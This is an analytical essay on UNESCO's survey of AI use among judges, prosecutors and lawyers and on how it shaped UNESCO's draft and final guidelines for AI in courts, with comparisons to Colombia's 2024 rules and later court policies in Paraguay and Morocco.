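The true share of AI users among judicial operators may have been well below 44%, but UNESCO's case for guidelines needs only a substantial number of users, most of them without rules or training. UNESCO opened the draft guidelines of August 2024 with the survey figures, under the heading "Why the Guidelines?", and turned to the dangers of careless use a few pages later. Together with the answers on regulation, this makes an argument in five steps:

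1. Many people who work in and around courts already use AI.
2. Few of them have guidelines or training.
3. Use without guidance endangers fair trials and confidentiality.
4. The people concerned want rules.
5. UNESCO should therefore issue guidelines.

The survey supports the claims about use, guidance, training and the wish for rules, at least for the people who answered.

UNESCO supports its claim about danger with evidence from outside the survey. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents saw risks in generative AI, but this measures concern, not harm. In the draft, UNESCO points to reports of court rulings and filings that cited nonexistent cases, and explains how chatbots produce such text. It adds that the EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law. This is good evidence that harm can occur, but it doesn't show how often.

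### Do guidelines reduce harm?

UNESCO's argument for court guidelines holds only if guidelines make harm less likely, and the survey provides no evidence on whether they do. About 51 respondents said their organisation had guidelines. UNESCO could have checked whether they used free accounts less often than the other respondents, but the published descriptions of the survey include no comparison of this kind. It would have been weak evidence anyway, because organisations that issue guidelines early may also employ more careful people. A better test would follow several courts that adopt guidelines at different times and count the invented citations and leaks of confidential data in each court before and after adoption.

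The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The draft lists Brazil both as a country with official guidance, dating from 2020, and as one where somebody cited rulings that did not exist. The United Kingdom issued guidance in 2023, yet Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) takes its example of misuse from the UK High Court, where false AI-generated arguments led to delays, extra costs and fines. Neither case proves that guidelines are useless, because Brazil's were older than ChatGPT and the UK's were for judges, not for the parties who submit arguments. The Colombian course taught people much more than guidelines could, but it did not make them any less likely to search for case law with chatbots.

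How well guidelines work depends on why people misuse AI tools. A clerk who doesn't know that a provider may train its models on her prompts can learn this from one sentence in a guideline. If she knows but pastes in the case file anyway because the hearing starts in an hour, a guideline probably won't stop her, but a safe tool supplied by the court might.

### From the survey to the final text

UNESCO was probably planning guidelines before it had any survey responses. The timeline in the draft guidelines starts with desk research in September 2023, the month the survey opened, and UNESCO used the questionnaire to ask whether it should issue guidelines. When UNESCO presented the results in May 2024, experts were already commenting on a first draft. In the draft, UNESCO names the survey as one of four kinds of source, alongside its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence,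 its earlier toolkits and guidance, and outside literature that includes other courts' rules. ITU therefore overstated the survey's role when it wrote on its page for the session that the survey "will be the basis" of the guidelines.

The experts commented in two rounds, and UNESCO put the third draft out for public consultation in August. It contained 13 principles, including proportionality, explainability and human oversight, followed by 20 recommendations for judicial organisations and 17 for individual judges and staff. UNESCO asked readers whether the principles were adequate, which ones it should add or delete, and whether generative AI needed its own principles. The English consultation closed on 5 September 2024. UNESCO also issued the document in Spanish, which made sense because half of the survey's respondents came from Latin America and the Caribbean. The International Association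 of Prosecutors forwarded the invitation to its members in its *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems*.

UNESCO planned to publish the final guidelines in November 2024. It held a launch event that December at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, but the event page, IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024), still describes the text as a draft. UNESCO published the final version, *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025), on 3 December 2025, about a year late. It officially launched the guidelines the next day in London, at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The published accounts don't explain the delay.

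The number of principles rose from 13 in the draft to 15 in the final text. Summaries of the final text don't list every principle, so it is hard to say which two are new. One may be contestability, the ability to challenge a decision made with the help of AI. The draft only recommended this to individual judges, but Saad, in *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts*, treats it as one of the requirements for any judicial decision.

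The fullest account of the final version is an article by the technology site Impacto TIC, reposted by MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry. The draft mentioned invented rulings in the United States, South Africa and Brazil, while the final version, according to the article, lists Canada, the United States, Brazil and Spain. UNESCO kept its central position, rejecting AI as a substitute for legal reasoning and human judgment.

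According to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, UNESCO now recommends that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI, to find good practices and prevent misuse. In the draft, UNESCO asked courts to evaluate the AI systems they had adopted, but not to find out how their staff used AI in general. A court that follows the new recommendation will be repeating UNESCO's survey on its own staff, with a complete list of whom to ask. If it starts before it issues rules, it will also learn whether the rules change how staff use AI.

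The survey continued to serve as a justification for the guidelines. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, writes in *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* that the gaps in training and governance were "a key driver" of the guidelines. CADE also mentions that a strong majority of respondents wanted mandatory rules, a result that UNESCO had left out of the draft's opening paragraph.

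### Findings and provisions

Several recommendations correspond closely to what respondents reported. The numbers in the table are those of the draft.

| Survey finding | Draft, August 2024 | Final text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% of users had free versions | Prohibit or restrict tools whose providers train on prompts or let third parties see them (2.4.3); put no personal or confidential data in prompts to external tools (3.3.1) | Prohibit personal and confidential data in prompts to commercial tools (MINCOM) |
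| Searching was the most common use of chatbots | General-purpose chatbots are unreliable as search engines and for legal analysis (3.3.3) | Language models are unreliable for in-depth legal analysis (MINCOM) |
| 9% had formal training | Offer training to those who will use AI (2.3.1) | Provide continuous training (MINCOM) |
| 9% reported guidelines at work | Adopt guidelines specific to the organisation (2.3.2) | Use the text as a reference for national and local rules (CADE) |

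On confidentiality, the survey counted free accounts, while the draft restricts tools according to their terms of use. Checking the terms is more exact, because a paid subscription may also allow the provider to train on prompts, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to read them. The final text kept the rule against putting confidential data in prompts. The summaries don't show whether it also kept the restriction on tools. Marval mentions only "specific measures" to protect data in systems from external or open-access providers.

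Respondents reported using chatbots to summarise, correct grammar, change the tone of a text, draft emails and explore topics. Recommendation 3.3.2 of the draft lists all of these as possible uses, provided that the user checks the result. UNESCO accepts the respondents' most common use, searching, only for material that the user already knows and can evaluate. A judge may therefore ask a chatbot for the name of a precedent she half remembers, because she will recognise the right answer, but she should not ask it whether any precedent exists. The summaries of the final version still include the warning about legal analysis but nothing about search engines.

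UNESCO's recommendations on training and local guidelines address the two 9% results. It wanted training to teach people which tools suit which tasks and how to assess the output critically. It wanted local guidelines to state which systems staff may use, for what purposes, and how to report incidents. CADE describes the final text as a reference for local rules, which is consistent with this recommendation but doesn't prove that the final text kept the wording.

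Other parts of the draft have little to do with the survey. Nine of the 20 recommendations for organisations concern the adoption of AI systems, including impact assessments, consultation and audits, but only 16% of the users in the survey had a tool from their organisation. These recommendations may well be good, but their support has to come from UNESCO's other sources. The draft also doesn't recommend that courts give their staff a vetted chatbot, an obvious remedy for the use of free accounts.

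### Binding force and audience

Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted binding rules on generative AI, but UNESCO's guidelines are not binding. UNESCO has no power to legislate for courts, and there is a good reason for an outside body not to have that power. Satterthwaite argues that it is vital for the judiciary to regulate its own use of AI, and she cites the survey to show how few organisations had begun to do so. On this view, UNESCO's role is to supply a model that national judiciaries can turn into rules. The demand for binding rules is therefore an argument for those judiciaries to act, and it supports UNESCO's guidelines only so far as they help them do so.

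UNESCO surveyed prosecutors and private lawyers along with judges, but it addressed the draft to courts, the bodies that govern them, and their judges and staff. That audience excludes the New York lawyers who cited invented cases, though UNESCO says that prosecutors, lawyers, bar associations and others could adapt most of the content. Without results by profession, it is unclear how common unguided use was among the people the draft addresses.

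The regulation of lawyers' AI use could reasonably be left to their own organisations. Satterthwaite also leaves it out, saying that independent bar associations have studied it extensively. But if lawyers are excluded, the survey gives less support to guidelines for courts than its total of 563 respondents suggests, because some of those respondents are lawyers.

### The author and the reviewers

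Gutiérrez helped design and run the survey, which asked whether UNESCO should issue guidelines. He then wrote the first draft of them, and the Impacto TIC article names him as the main author of the final text. He was a natural choice because he had studied the subject for years, but the published accounts don't say when UNESCO asked him to write the guidelines.

The 20 experts named in the draft as contributors had many chances to correct him. They came from countries including Canada, Senegal, India and Kenya. Three are serving or retired judges, and most of the rest are academics, lawyers or policy specialists. Contributors Amanda Leal, Anthony Wong and Miriam Stankovich also sat on the panel that launched the survey results, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Stankovich was a principal author of the toolkit on which the draft builds.

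The public consultation reached further, covering 41 countries according to MINCOM, which lists Colombia's judiciary among the contributors. Saad's figure of more than 36,000 judicial actors consulted in over 160 countries is wrong, because UNESCO trained that many people but did not consult them all.

This review could improve the recommendations, but it could not correct flaws in the survey's sample or show that guidelines work. Many of the recommendations don't depend on the survey's results, though. Advice to keep confidential files out of a free chatbot, for example, would be sound even if only 5% of judges used one.

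### Colombia's rules of December 2024

Colombia had binding rules a year before UNESCO finished its guidelines. On 16 December 2024, the country's Superior Council of the Judiciary issued *Agreement PCSJA24-12243*, which told judges and court staff to "avoid" the free versions of general or commercial chatbots. They must also keep personal and confidential data out of any tool whose provider appropriates the data, allows others to see it or trains models on it. The council requires its own judges and staff to comply and offers the rules as guidance to everyone else involved in the justice system.

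The council sorted permitted uses by risk. Staff may use AI for routine tasks such as drafting official letters, translating and preparing presentations. They may also use it to search for case law or summarise judgments if they review the results in detail. Using it to summarise testimony, simulate possible decisions or help with the reasons for a ruling requires special care over transparency, accountability and privacy. Judges and staff may not use AI to assess evidence or make value judgments. For any use of generative AI that the list doesn't cover, they need a tool that the council has provided or approved.

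These rules treat free chatbots more strictly than UNESCO's draft, which restricts them only if their terms expose the data. A clerk can follow the Colombian rule without reading the terms of use, since she knows whether she is paying. But the rule discourages harmless uses, such as asking a free chatbot to explain a technical term. The council is more permissive than UNESCO on legal search and relies on users to check what they find.

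UNESCO's survey played at most an indirect part in this. In the preamble, the council cites the Constitutional Court's ruling in the Cartagena case, which had ordered the council to issue guidance. It also cites its own July 2024 survey, in which nearly 92% of respondents considered guidelines necessary. The council doesn't mention UNESCO's survey there, but it does mention an alliance with UNESCO, formalised on 10 October 2024, through which it received comments and could draw on the guidelines then in preparation.

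Some of the same people were also involved in both texts. The Constitutional Court had invited testimony from Gutiérrez and from Agneris Sampieri, another contributor to UNESCO's draft, according to a UNESCO notice on the GCED Clearinghouse. Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to the council, was also among the 20 experts. Colombia's rules show that a judiciary could make ideas like UNESCO's binding within months, but they are not independent evidence that the ideas are right.

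### Courts and training since the final text

Paraguay is the clearest case of a court system acting in line with the 2025 Guidelines. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that the country's Supreme Court adopted a policy that limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when it influences proceedings. UNESCO helped develop the policy, which Digital Watch describes as aligned with the Guidelines. An entry in a Universidad de los Andes database, *Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems*, calls the policy's provisions mandatory.

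Saad writes that courts, "including constitutional courts", already cite and use the Guidelines, without naming any. She may have had Colombia in mind, but the UNESCO text that its Constitutional Court praised in 2024 was the 2023 training toolkit.

Similar rules elsewhere are weak evidence of UNESCO's influence, because a judicial council could easily decide to keep rulings under human control without reading UNESCO's text. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (2026) reported on 1 December that Morocco's judicial council had issued a circular that confines AI to preparatory work and forbids using it to replace the judge. UNESCO recommends much the same, but so do many others. UNDP counts at least ten jurisdictions in Asia and the Pacific that have issued, ordered or begun consulting on AI guidance for courts, and finds that these frameworks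 consistently keep decisions about people's rights under human control.

UNESCO has also responded to the lack of training. On 27 April 2026, it and the University of Oxford opened a free online course that takes about 12 hours and builds on the Guidelines. The announcement, reposted in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026), lists prosecutors and lawyers among the intended students, so the course serves professions to which the Guidelines apply only if adapted. It also teaches judges to scrutinise AI-generated evidence, which the published survey results do not cover. The course is a quarter of the length of the Colombian one, so it may do little to change habits that the longer course did not change.

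### Old figures in the present tense

People still cite the survey as if it were new. CADE called it "recent" when the Guidelines came out, two years after respondents had answered. The law firm OlarteMoure wrote in *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* that 44% were "already using such tools" and that only 9% had received training. In June 2026, UNDP also reported the 44% figure in the present tense and didn't say when UNESCO ran the survey, though Satterthwaite does give the year.

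The survey's age matters most for the figure on guidelines. UNDP's count of jurisdictions and the new rules in Latin America, where half of the respondents lived, suggest that the figure is out of date. Colombian courts, for example, had no rules on AI when UNESCO ran the survey in 2023, but they have them now.
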